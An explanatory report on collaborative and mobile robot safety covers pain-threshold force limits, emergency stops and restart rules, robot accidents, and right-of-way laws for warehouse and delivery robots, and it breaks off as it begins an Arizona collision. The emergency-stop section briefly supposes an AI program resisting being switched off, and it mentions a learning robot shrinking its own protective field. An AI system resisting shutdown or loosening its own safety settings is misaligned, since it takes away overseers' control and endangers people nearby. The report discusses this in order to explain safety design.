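The Mainz team pressed a small probe against 29 places on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, steadily increasing the force. The pain threshold was the force at which the pressure began to feel painful. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the median threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 at the pad of the index finger. At the finger, a tenth of the people felt pain by 35 newtons, and another tenth felt none until the force exceeded 102. The team recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements and concluded that the thresholds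 were a safe limit for clamping healthy people.

However, the Mainz study supplied only the pressure limits for a fairly sharp object clamping the body. The force limits for blunt contact, which the worked example uses, came from the literature search. Behrens and colleagues call these force limits preliminary and ran a study to replace them.

Researchers tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body without injuring anyone. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin until the volunteer pressed a switch. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot slightly faster each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before the blow.

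The results for the hand were close to the existing limits, but those for the chest were much lower. Behrens and colleagues proposed 110 newtons for a blunt blow to the chest, compared with 280 in the standard. At 110 newtons, the arm in the worked example could move at only 0.21 metres per second, not 0.54. The chest tests used one foam-covered disc 3 centimetres across, on the breastbones of just 20 people and the pectoral muscles of ten men, so 110 newtons isn't a firm figure either. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the standard is too lenient for the chest. DGUV says the standards committees have the new data and will consider them in the next revision.

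The pressure limits may have a similar problem. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure on 11 people with an identical probe, and the Mainz thresholds were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. At the abdomen, the Mainz threshold was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), a separate study of 90 Korean men, reported thresholds much closer to the lower values.

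### What the limits leave out

A single force limit for each body region does little to account for the shape of a tool. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so when pressure is the limiting factor, halving the area halves the permitted speed. The specification rules out sharp shapes on the robot, but a gripper may hold a part with a sharp edge. In their pendulum trial, Han and colleagues struck 37 young men on the upper arm and thigh with a wedge and with a rounded cylinder. The wedge generally caused pain at a lower force, and the researchers doubted that one limit per body part could cover robots of different shapes.

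The effect of size is less straightforward. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed square probes of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six places tested, the middle probe, 14 millimetres across, took the most force to cause pain, though one might expect the largest to. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 64 newtons with the middle probe, 32 with the largest and 20 with the smallest. The sample was tiny and the researchers have no explanation yet. But the Mainz study and several later ones used the middle probe, so if the result holds up, their thresholds may be too high for objects of other sizes.

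The volunteers were also healthier than the public and more often male. According to the Mainz summary, its results do not readily apply to sick people. Women had lower thresholds in several body regions, and Behrens and colleagues calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. The Korean trials and the one by Lucas and colleagues tested only men. This imbalance matters less in a factory than in a care home, where ISO 10218 doesn't apply.

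The limits treat each collision as a single event and do not cover repeated contact. But someone who carries a panel with a robot, or guides its arm all day, is under load for hours. Zanella and colleagues note that this could strain muscles and joints in ways that existing standards do not address.

### Setting the speed by the nearest body part

An integrator who doesn't know which part of the body a robot might hit has to assume it could hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that assuming both contact with the face and a constant risk of clamping would limit one light arm, the Franka Emika Panda, to about 0.10 metres per second. If the robot could detect that only a person's arm or torso was within reach, and that neither could be trapped, it could move more than ten times as fast.

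In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, David Bricher and Andreas Müller tried to recover some of this speed with a depth camera and learned image recognition. Their robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs around it. It moved at up to 1.6 metres per second when nobody was near. When a body part came too close, the robot slowed to the speed allowed for that part, which was 0.05 metres per second for the skull and lower legs, 0.10 for the hands, arms and chest, and 0.20 for the thighs. They had found these speeds by driving the robot's arm into a force gauge and applying the clamping limits. The 0.10 for the hand is close to the 0.13 in the worked example for a hand that cannot move.

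They compared four recognition methods with a laser scanner and with no sensing at all.

| Sensing | Longest delay measured | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| None (always at the lowest speed) | – | 35.1 s |
| Laser scanner | – | 27.0 s |
| Camera, outline of the whole person | 0.56 s | 25.6 s |
| Camera, box around the person | 0.37 s | 24.8 s |
| Camera, position of the joints | 0.31 s | 22.8 s |
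| Camera, outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 22.8 s |

The best method was about 15 per cent faster than the scanner. But the scanner alone achieved two thirds of the total time saving just by detecting whether anyone was near.

Outlining each body part was the most accurate method overall, with errors of about 15 centimetres in depth and 7 to 9 in the other directions. It was also the slowest, with a delay of 0.81 seconds. A person walks 1.3 metres in that time, and the separation distance has to include this. Beyond about 5 metres from the camera, depth errors could exceed half a metre, and in certain poses the system failed to find the person at all. Mistaking a hand for a thigh would double the permitted speed here, an error that a scanner that only detects obstacles can't make. Bricher and Müller present the work as a feasibility study with one test subject and one task, not as a certified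 safety system.

### Who decides how much a robot may hurt someone

Even in that system, the learned model only locates the body parts. Engineers measured the speeds in advance against limits set by a standards committee, and the robot does not make any tradeoff between bruising a person and finishing a cycle faster.

The specification says that unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, but the committee set the clamping pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. At that pressure, three quarters of them would already have felt some pain. The margin above it protects people from injury, since bruising or swelling seems to begin at roughly three times the force that first hurts.

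Some researchers think this margin is too generous. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) call the present limits extremely restrictive for efficiency, and they measured how much pain 40 young men could bear as a possible alternative basis for the limits. Behrens and colleagues want the field to discuss whether future standards should allow contact up to the onset of injury. Permitted speed rises in proportion to force, so tripling the force limits would let robots move three times as fast. Employers would get most of the added output while workers got the bruises, which is a good reason for a standards committee to decide the limits rather than leaving them to a robot's control software.

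## What happens when a person orders a stop, and who may restart the robot?

When a person presses an emergency stop, a safety circuit stops the robot no matter what its program is doing. The robot stays still until somebody releases the button and gives a separate command to start. Almost anyone nearby may stop a robot, but the rules for restarting it are much stricter, because robots have killed people who were still within reach when a colleague restarted the machine.

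### From the button to the brakes

An emergency stop button usually has two electrical contacts, which stay closed while the robot runs. A small current flows through them to a safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the task. Pressing the button forces the contacts open, and a latch keeps them open. When the current stops, the safety controller signals the drives, which power the motors. The drives cut the power either at once (category 0) or after bringing the arm to rest (category 1), and brakes on the joints then hold the arm in place. Springs close these brakes unless electricity holds them open, so they also close in a power cut.

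A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button, because the current stops either way. If the button worked by sending a current, a damaged cable could disable it without anyone noticing. The second contact is a backup in case the first sticks.

*Towards safety4.0* (Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues, 2022) lists the standard safety functions that control a robot at standstill. "Safe torque off" prevents the motors from driving the arm, "safe brake control" operates the brakes, and "safe operating stop" monitors an arm that is standing still with its motors powered.

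None of this depends on the task program, so the stop works even if that program has crashed or contains a mistake. It would also work if the program resisted being switched off, as some people fear AI systems might, provided the program could not alter the safety circuit.

The longest part of an emergency stop is usually the time a person takes to react. With the braking figures used earlier, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 35 centimetres between the signal and standstill. If somebody needs a second to notice the danger and hit the button, the arm travels 1.35 metres before stopping. This delay is another reason to treat the button as only a back-up.

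### Why stopping takes priority

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes most of these design rules legal requirements. A machine's stop control must have priority over its start controls. Once someone orders a stop, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The mode an operator selects, such as manual or automatic, overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop, which must work in all modes. Where machines work together, the stop must also be able to halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as a conveyor feeding the robot.

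The stop command stays in effect after the person lets go of the button, until somebody deliberately disengages the button, typically by twisting or pulling it. Disengaging the button makes a restart possible but does not itself restart the machine.

European Union rules require remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if they receive no validation signal within a set time. Engineers often summarise this as "loss of signal means stop", but that is too broad. For machinery in general, a power or network failure must not create a hazard, and protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. A fixed arm could therefore keep working through a network failure as long as its scanner still protected people.

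The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. For example, a robot learning to pack faster may not shrink its own protective field to do so.

### Working within reach of the arm

A person programming a robot often has to stand beside it while it moves, to check that the gripper lines up with a part. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter written for inspectors, warns that some of the usual safeguards may be inactive in this manual mode. The programmer relies on a handheld switch instead.

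The enabling switch is usually built into the teach pendant, the portable controller an operator uses to move the robot arm. It has three positions, and the robot can move only while she holds it in the middle one. If she lets go or squeezes too hard, the robot stops. A simple hold-to-run button would protect someone who fainted or dropped the pendant, but a person who is frightened or getting an electric shock may clench her hand and keep the button pressed. Holding the enabling switch in the middle only allows the arm to respond to her other commands and doesn't start it moving.

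In manual mode the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second while someone is within reach. If the programmer takes half a second to react and the braking figures are the same as before, the arm would travel about 17 centimetres before stopping, compared with 2.1 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second. Bdiwi and colleagues describe a second manual mode on some industrial robots, which runs at full speed but requires the worker to stay outside the cell.

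OSHA gives an example of a robot that moved unexpectedly and struck a worker during programming. The possible causes it lists include the worker not knowing what movements the program would make and not having a pendant with an enabling device.

A programmer beside the arm also needs to know that nobody else can start it. Single point of control means that while one device controls the robot's movement, no other device can start the robot or override that device. While the programmer holds the pendant, neither a colleague at the main panel nor the computer that runs the production line can set the arm moving. The European Union has a similar rule for machines with more than one control position, but it exempts stop controls, so the colleague at the panel can still stop the robot.

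The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 lists single point of control, the enabling function and the restart interlock as safety functions, so they need the same kind of proof of reliability as a sensor-triggered stop. An ordinary software setting that blocked remote commands would not normally meet that requirement.

### When a robot may restart by itself

Under the European Union's regulation, a machine may generally start only when somebody deliberately operates a control. This also applies to restarting after a stop, whatever caused it. But a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

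The packing arm described at the beginning depends on that exception. OSHA accepts automatic resumption under speed and separation monitoring (SSM) if the sensors keep detecting people for as long as they remain in the area.

A gate switch or a light curtain detects that someone has crossed the boundary of a robot's cell, but not whether she is still inside. When the gate closes again, she may have left, or she may have pulled it shut from the inside. A scanner that covers the whole floor can detect her if nothing blocks its view. If the sensors monitor only the boundary, a person therefore needs to check that the cell is empty.

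Bdiwi and colleagues base the type of stop and the restart rule on whether people are expected in the cell. In cells that people enter only in unusual situations such as emergencies, entering a danger area triggers a category 1 stop, and somebody has to confirm before the robot moves again. In cells where a person and a robot share a task, entering triggers a category 2 stop and the robot restarts automatically. This seems sensible, because an unexpected entry is worth investigating, and a worker who collects a tray every two minutes would soon press a confirmation button without looking if asked to confirm each time.

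| Why the robot stopped | What has to happen before it moves again |
|---|---|
| A worker entered an SSM zone | Sensors detect that everyone has left |
| Someone entered a cell where people do not normally work | A person checks that the cell is empty and confirms |
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | A person disengages the button, then gives a start command |
| The programmer let go of the enabling switch | She holds it in the middle position again and commands a movement |
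| A maintenance worker locked off the power | She removes her own lock, and someone starts the robot |

The European Union requires either that an operator at any control position can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. Integrators usually put the reset button outside the cell, where the person pressing it can see the whole area and nobody inside can reach it.

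Locking off the power gives the person at risk control over the restart. Before she enters the robot's workspace, she switches off the supply and fastens her own padlock to the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. OSHA describes a case in which a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. A lock would have prevented this. OSHA adds that switching on the power should never be enough to make a robot move.

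### Accidents in which the stop did not protect

On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old maintenance worker went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A colleague who didn't know he was still inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an accident notice on a safety website. The automatic stop protected him only until somebody cancelled it. Putting his own lock on the power supply would have prevented the restart.

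An interlocked door can fail in a similar way. On 5 February 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm struck the employee, who went to hospital with ruptured intestines. This brief account comes from an OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. It is unclear what started the arm. But a door switch detects only whether the door is closed, so it gives the same signal whether or not someone is inside.

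In another case, the victim had asked for the restart. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to see whether the problem was fixed. The employee watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles, then entered the space of one of them during the third. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* gives this account, also from an OSHA summary.

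A better reset procedure would not have prevented that death, because the restart itself hurt nobody. The employee needed a device that would stop the running robot when a person came close, and the summary mentions none. The employee had also just watched two cycles without incident, which may have made the third seem predictable. OSHA says the most common human error in programming and maintenance is becoming so familiar with a robot that one stands in a dangerous place.

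Sensors are often involved in these accidents. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker. In a fatal case that Michigan State University investigated, a worker was cleaning sensors inside a moulding press or similar machine and moved a connector. The robot arm came forward, struck the worker in the back and pushed the worker's head against the upper die.

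The Michigan installation had a key system that should have prevented this. Workers were supposed to take a key out of the robot's control panel before opening the gate. But the system was faulty, and the gate itself had no interlock. The gate opened while the other key was still in the panel and the robot was in automatic mode.

A robot waiting for a signal can look switched off, and a person cleaning one of its sensors may trigger that signal. The European Union addresses this hazard in its rules for operating modes that let a machine run with a guard open or a protective device disabled. In such a mode, the machine must prevent anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by acting on a sensor, even by accident. If the designer can't meet this and the related conditions together, the machine needs other measures that make the work area safe.

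Somebody may also have to move a stopped arm to free the person it has trapped. After the Michigan accident, an employee told police that backing the robot away with the teach pendant required a code. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, which ISO also lists as a topic for the instruction handbook. The European Union requires emergency stops to trigger protective movements where necessary. For example, a pair of rollers might need to open to release a hand.

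### How many people robots injure

OSHA's *Accident Search Results* gives a partial count for the United States. It lists the results of a keyword search for "Robot" in OSHA's summaries of accidents it investigated. The 20 newest entries run from January 2019 to February 2024. Excluding one death from natural causes, they record eight deaths and eleven non-fatal accidents.

The true total is almost certainly higher. The list omits the injury of 5 February 2019, which falls within the same period. But it includes cases in which the robot's role is doubtful, such as an employee who lost part of a finger while removing a tyre from a rim. Deaths are nearly as common as injuries in the list, which suggests that most minor injuries are missing from it. Nobody can turn the count into a rate without knowing how many hours people spend near robots.

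The list is even less useful for estimating how many accidents happen during maintenance. Only two of the 20 titles clearly mention maintenance, one about an employee who died while lubricating rollers and the other about an employee who broke a leg while adjusting a sensor. Most of the others name only the injury or the machine. OSHA cites older studies from Sweden and Japan which indicated that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, but it gives no percentage. The pattern is plausible, because maintenance brings people past the guards that keep them away during production.

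### Why people get round safeguards

OSHA names time pressure as one source of danger. Employers, and sometimes workers, want production running again as soon as possible, and people in a hurry may overlook safety functions, skip shutdown steps or fail to notice where a colleague is standing. OSHA tells its inspectors to check that nobody has removed or disabled any safeguards before workers go near a robot.

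The European Union treats the bypassing of safeguards partly as a design problem. Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass, but they must also obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. Where possible, they should let people change tools and do maintenance without removing the guard or disabling the device. A guard that makes an ordinary job difficult gives people a reason to bypass it, and so, probably, does a reset that requires a long walk to the panel after every minor stop.

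Accident reports are a poor measure of how often workers disable safeguards, because they leave out the shifts on which somebody did so and nobody got hurt. OSHA's manual contains no estimate, and anonymous surveys of workers would be a better way to get one.

### Supervising a mobile machine from a distance

A driverless truck may have no operator nearby to press a button or check the area before a restart. The European Union therefore requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that lets a person elsewhere receive information and alerts from the machine and give it a few orders. The information must show the supervisor completely and accurately what the machine is doing, and alerts must warn of any dangerous or unforeseen situation that needs intervention.

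The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. She may do so only when she can see the area where it moves and works, directly or indirectly (for example, through cameras), and when the machine's protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

Read literally, the visibility condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor whose camera feed failed could not order a stop, just when she might want one most. The drafters can hardly have intended this. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by treating a lost view as an inactive supervisory function, so the machine would stop by itself.

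The machine also has to perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a supervisor's orders. An order to stop takes priority over a truck's task. But if the supervisor starts the truck without noticing someone in front of it, the truck's detection system still has to protect that person, whose safety takes priority over the order to start.

Lawmakers amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the regulation will also apply. The amendment concerns AI that performs safety functions in machines, such as a vision system that detects people, and not AI that only makes a machine faster or more convenient. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the technical requirements for high-risk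 AI into the machinery rules, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's document lists human oversight among the subjects to carry over into those rules, but the government expects few machines to be affected at present.

The European Union's regulation lets manufacturers choose how to manage the truck's everyday encounters with people, based on their risk assessment. The machine can work inside an enclosed zone with a protected perimeter, or it can carry devices that detect nearby people, animals and obstacles. Some machines will need both. The regulation does not specify who should go first when the truck and a person meet in an aisle.

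## Who has the right of way between a mobile robot and a person on foot?

In a factory or warehouse, a mobile robot usually has to stop for anyone in its path, although the site may also tell staff to keep out of the robot's way. Japan and several US states require delivery robots on public pavements to give way to people on foot.

A machine standard specifies what the robot must detect and how reliably it must stop, but not whether the robot or the person has priority. Site rules cover how staff should behave around the robots. Traffic law sets a right of way, which determines who may go first when two paths conflict.

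### Detecting a person in the path

The main international standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, whose current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). It covers automated guided vehicles, which traditionally follow a set route, and mobile robots that plan their own. One clause deals with detecting people in the truck's path. It defines the path as the area that the truck, its load and any trailers sweep as they move, so a crate that sticks out on one side widens it.

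A truck can detect people with a bumper, a pressure-sensitive device that stops it on contact. The standard also describes a "virtual bumper", a non-contact sensor, such as a laser scanner, that monitors one or more zones. When somebody enters a zone, the truck can stop, slow down or change its path.

Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) gives the minimum performance levels from the 2020 edition. Person detection, brake control and the emergency stop all need PL d, one level higher than the default for a robot arm's emergency stop. Overspeed detection needs PL c, and it matters because a scanner's protective field is long enough only if the truck travels no faster than the designers assumed.

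Testers check the detection by putting cylinders in the truck's path. An upright cylinder represents a leg, and one lying on the floor represents a person who has fallen. Cylinders make the test easy to repeat, but they can't reproduce a person stepping into the path at the last moment.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a similar test on a robot that cleans underpasses. The testers used a black cylinder, following IEC 63327, a standard for floor-cleaning machines. Black is presumably hard to detect because dark surfaces reflect little of a scanner's light. The robot's certified front scanner detected the objects, and the robot stopped in time. In a trial in a park, a cleaning robot's camera failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. The camera was not part of a safety function, so protection depended on the bumper.

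### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers before reacting plus its braking distance:

d = v·Tr + v²/2a

where v is its speed, Tr its reaction time and a its braking rate. The table assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared. This is gentler than the robot arm's braking in the earlier example, because a truck that brakes hard may throw off its load.

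| Speed | Travel before reacting | Braking distance | Total | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.05 m | 0.11 m | 0.5 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.72 m | 0.96 m | 1.4 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.30 m | 1.13 m | 1.43 m | 1.7 s |

At five times the speed, the robot needs almost fourteen times the distance to stop, so a bumper can be enough for a slow robot but not for a fast one. Because a bumper detects a person only by touching her, the robot has to stop within the depth of its padding. A soft bumper would have to be a little over 11 centimetres deep at 0.3 metres per second and almost a metre and a half deep at 1.5 metres per second.

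Faster trucks therefore need sensors that work at a distance. Chris Soranno of the sensor maker Sick explains in Control Design's expert Q&A *How AMRs and AGVs collaborate with humans* (2022) that many scanners can switch detection zones as the vehicle moves. A truck can use a long zone at full speed, a shorter one when it slows down and a differently shaped one for turning.

In the cleaning trials, one robot aimed for 0.3 metres per second when driving itself. When a person drove it remotely, it went faster than its protection was designed for, and the impact force exceeded the acceptable limit.

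### Stepping out from behind a rack

A person who walks out from behind a storage rack may enter a robot's path when the robot is too close to stop. Suppose she steps out 1 metre ahead of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second, then freezes. Even if the robot reacts and brakes as designed, it hits her at about 0.9 metres per second.

ISO 3691-4 defines the detection system as one that detects "persons in the path of a truck", which suggests that the detection requirement protects people who are already in the path. The robot's stopping distance is 1.43 metres. If the standard made the same allowance for walking as the separation formula for robot arms, the robot would have to start braking when a person walking straight towards it was 4.15 metres away.

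There is a practical case for leaving the allowance out. A truck that stopped for everyone within four metres would hardly move in a busy aisle. People can usually see a truck coming and step aside, and walking into one that has stopped is unlikely to do much harm. This reasoning is weakest at a blind corner, where the person can't see the truck coming and the scanner can't detect the person.

The standard's annex on preparing the site covers some of these places. Pilz lists corners from which someone could enter the robot's path among the danger spots to look for, and suggests lower speeds or extra stopping devices where needed. Based on the braking figures above, a robot that can see only 1 metre past the end of a rack should travel at no more than about 1.2 metres per second, or about 0.8 metres per second if it can see only half a metre.

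A site could also add sensors on the ceiling, as proposed by Daniel Weiss of the supplier Newark, another of the experts in Control Design. He says that mobile robots have "tunnel vision" because all their sensors are on board. Ceiling sensors could warn a robot about someone behind a rack, but they would have to meet the same reliability requirements as the scanner before anyone could treat the warning as protection.

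### Room to pass

Whether a robot may go round a person depends on how much space is left on each side. ISO divides the places where trucks work into zones:

- An operating zone is any defined area in which a truck works.
- An operating hazard zone is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a place with little clearance or one where the truck picks up loads.
- A restricted zone is enclosed to keep out unauthorised people.
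- A confined zone is enclosed to keep everyone out.

According to Pilz, a truck may travel at full speed in an ordinary operating zone if it has at least 500 millimetres of clearance on each side. This leaves room for someone to stand between the truck and a wall without being crushed. If the clearance is between 100 and 500 millimetres, the site has to declare an operating hazard zone, put up warnings and limit the truck to 1.2 metres per second. These figures come from the 2020 edition of the ISO standard. The 2023 edition updated the annex on zones, and ISO has since marked the standard for revision, so an integrator should check the figures against the current text.

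Pilz gives the example of a truck meeting a person in an aisle beside a production line. If she is standing in the middle, the truck must stop because there isn't enough room to pass. If she is close to one side, the truck may go round her as long as it keeps 500 millimetres from her and from the wall, though it may have to slow down and use smaller protective fields. If it can pass only by going closer to the wall than that, the stretch along the wall becomes an operating hazard zone.

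A truck 0.8 metres wide needs an aisle at least 2.4 metres wide to pass a person who takes up 0.6 metres with full clearance. If the truck is allowed to come within 100 millimetres of the wall, 2 metres is enough. The site therefore has to choose between trucks that always travel slowly along the aisle and trucks that travel fast but stop whenever somebody is in the way.

In this example, the truck can yield by steering around the person or by stopping, but only the stop is safety-rated. If the steering software misjudges the gap, the scanner should still stop the truck. The standard requires proof of reliability only for stopping.

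### What the scanners miss

A typical safety scanner sweeps its laser through one horizontal plane, so it detects only what crosses that plane. MiR, which makes a line of warehouse robots, warns in its *General safety precautions* that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors on the robot. Cameras and proximity sensors may detect objects at other heights, but nobody should rely on them for protection.

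As a result, the robot may drive over people's feet, which its protective fields do not account for, and MiR tells employers to provide safety shoes. It may also hit a ladder with someone standing on it, since most of the person is above the plane. It can't reliably detect glass walls, overhanging objects, low pallets, the forks of a forklift or a staircase going down.

Employers can't solve these problems just by marking a no-go area on the robot's map. MiR warns that these "forbidden zones" are not safety-rated, because a robot with a position error or a blocked wheel can drive into one. MiR recommends physical barriers, such as bollards, at staircases.

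Scanners also can't identify what they detect. In the Control Design answers, Theo Jacobs of Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, said in 2022 that no safety sensor could reliably distinguish between a robot, a human and an obstacle. Some robots used ordinary cameras to recognise people and warn them that the robot was approaching, but the protective stop did not depend on that recognition. A truck with such a safety sensor gives a cardboard box the same priority as a person. This is clumsy but fairly safe, because the truck does not have to recognise a person before it stops.

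### Dividing the work between maker, integrator and user

The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, divides responsibility for these limits among three parties. ANSI explains that part 1 requires the maker to design a robot whose risks are acceptable in a "specified operating environment" and to document that environment. Part 2 requires the integrator to make the robot or fleet safe for a particular task and site. Part 3 sets out the user's responsibilities for operating it safely there. A3 reissued part 1 in 2026 with no technical changes from the 2020 text.

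For example, a maker might specify a dry, level floor. The integrator would check that the factory has one, and the user would have to keep it dry. If a spill halved the robot's braking rate, its stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second would rise from 1.43 to 2.55 metres. The robot would then stop too late, even though its scanner would still detect a person on time.

R15.08 also had to reconcile two conflicting rules about restarting after a stop, according to IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, written by Carole Franklin of the trade group that developed R15.08. The robot arm standard of the time required somebody outside the cell to restart an arm after a protective stop, except in collaborative applications. The standard for automated guided vehicles let a vehicle continue by itself once the obstacle had gone. Both standards applied to a robot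 arm mounted on a mobile base.

Each rule suits its machine, because somebody may still be inside a robot cell after its gate closes, whereas a truck can check the floor it is about to cross. If a person had to restart the truck after every stop, it would stand in the aisle until somebody came. But an automatic restart can surprise people who have got used to the robot standing still. After standing still for more than 10 seconds, MiR's robots flash their lights and sound a warning before they move, and disabling this warning voids their certification to ISO 3691-4 and R15.08.

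Both standards are written for sites where people know about the robots. ANSI says R15.08 is mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to interact safely with them. ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people "without specific training, instruction or awareness". A hospital corridor that visitors use seems to fit that definition, though the standard might cover the same robot in the hospital's basement.

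### When people have to give way

Many workplaces tell people on foot to give way to forklifts, because a loaded forklift needs a long distance to stop and the load may block the driver's view. Others give pedestrians priority, often at marked crossings. A robot that stops for people can work under either rule, because its safety function stops it regardless of who has priority.

Staff can be expected to keep clear of a robot that should also stop for them. Similarly, a driver has to try to avoid someone who crosses against the lights, even though that person shouldn't have crossed. If staff keep clear, the robot stops less often and nobody's safety depends on the scanner. If someone forgets, the scanner should still stop the robot.

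In some places, though, only the person can give way. To dock at a charger or pick up a cart, a robot has to come closer to an object than its protective field normally allows, so its control system temporarily suspends, or "mutes", the field. MiR warns that the robot could then hit anybody standing beside it. The company tells employers to mark docking areas with tape as operating hazard zones and to instruct staff not to stand there while the robot docks.

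When a workplace uses both kinds of rule, each side may start to rely on the other. A manufacturer could excuse poor detection by pointing to the rule that staff must keep clear, much as Litton pointed to Ford's procedures after Robert Williams was killed in 1979. Staff could also stop watching for robots because the robots always stop. Pilz treats training and procedures as ways to reduce the risk that remains after technical measures. That order seems right, since a tired or new worker will eventually stand in the wrong place.

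Jacobs points out that a robot that chooses its own route is also harder for people to avoid, because it may approach them unexpectedly. He suggests adding protective fields at the sides. A painted line on the floor can show people where a truck on a fixed route will go, but not which way a free-roaming robot will turn.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

People on a public pavement can't be assumed to have had training, so legislators have to decide who goes first. Many US state laws call a delivery robot a "personal delivery device". According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, the state classifies these robots as pedestrians and gives them the same rights, but in pedestrian areas they "must yield the right-of-way to all pedestrians and pedalcyclists".

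The Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* currently requires a device to "yield to or not obstruct" the right of way of any other traffic, including people on foot. This seems to give the robot lower priority than cars as well as people. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a robot at a crossing would presumably have the same priority over drivers as a pedestrian.

Arizona's earlier law, the Arizona Legislature's *§ 28-913 Personal delivery devices; operation; insurance* (2019), was closer to Pennsylvania's. It gave devices all the "rights and duties" of pedestrians, except where a rule could not apply to a machine. Its sponsor, state representative Kelly Townsend, told reporters it was meant to make robots obey the law, not to treat them as humans with rights, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona law gives delivery robots same rights as pedestrians*. The state repealed that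 text in 2020. The new text still requires devices to follow the rules for pedestrians but does not mention rights.

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act, which took effect on 1 April 2023, requires delivery robots to give way to people on foot. The robots use the same parts of the road as pedestrians and follow the same signals. Each robot must have an emergency stop button that is easy to reach from the front and back and stands out in colour from its surroundings. Police officers may stop or move a robot to prevent danger. Operators must notify the local public safety commission in advance and include the stop button's location. The trade ministry, METI, summarises these rules in *令和４年改正道路交通法（遠隔操作型小型車の交通方法等）の概要*.

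Speed limits differ more than the rules on giving way. Japan allows robots under remote human control to travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour, a brisk walking pace, according to METI. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits* allows 12 miles per hour (about 19 kilometres per hour) in pedestrian areas. Local authorities may lower that limit where it is unsafe, but not below 7 miles per hour. According to Pittsburgh City Paper, Pennsylvania also allows 12 miles per hour on pavements and lets robots weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms), while Washington state limits them to 120 pounds.

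| | Japan | Arizona | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to | Pedestrians | All other traffic | Pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas |
| Top speed among pedestrians | 6 km/h | 19 km/h | 19 km/h |
| Stopping distance, braking at 1 m/s² | 1.7 m | 15.5 m | 15.5 m |
| Stopping distance, braking at 3 m/s² | 0.8 m | 5.9 m | 5.9 m |

The last two rows also assume a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Even with the harder braking, a robot at the Arizona limit could not stop in time for a person who came out of a doorway 5 metres ahead. The duty to yield is therefore hard to meet at the speed the same law permits, unless the robot slows down wherever its view is blocked.

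### The collision at Arizona State University

On 22 September 2023 a delivery robot knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which runs fleets of six-wheeled food delivery robots. Security cameras recorded the collision from two angles, so the basic facts are fairly clear.

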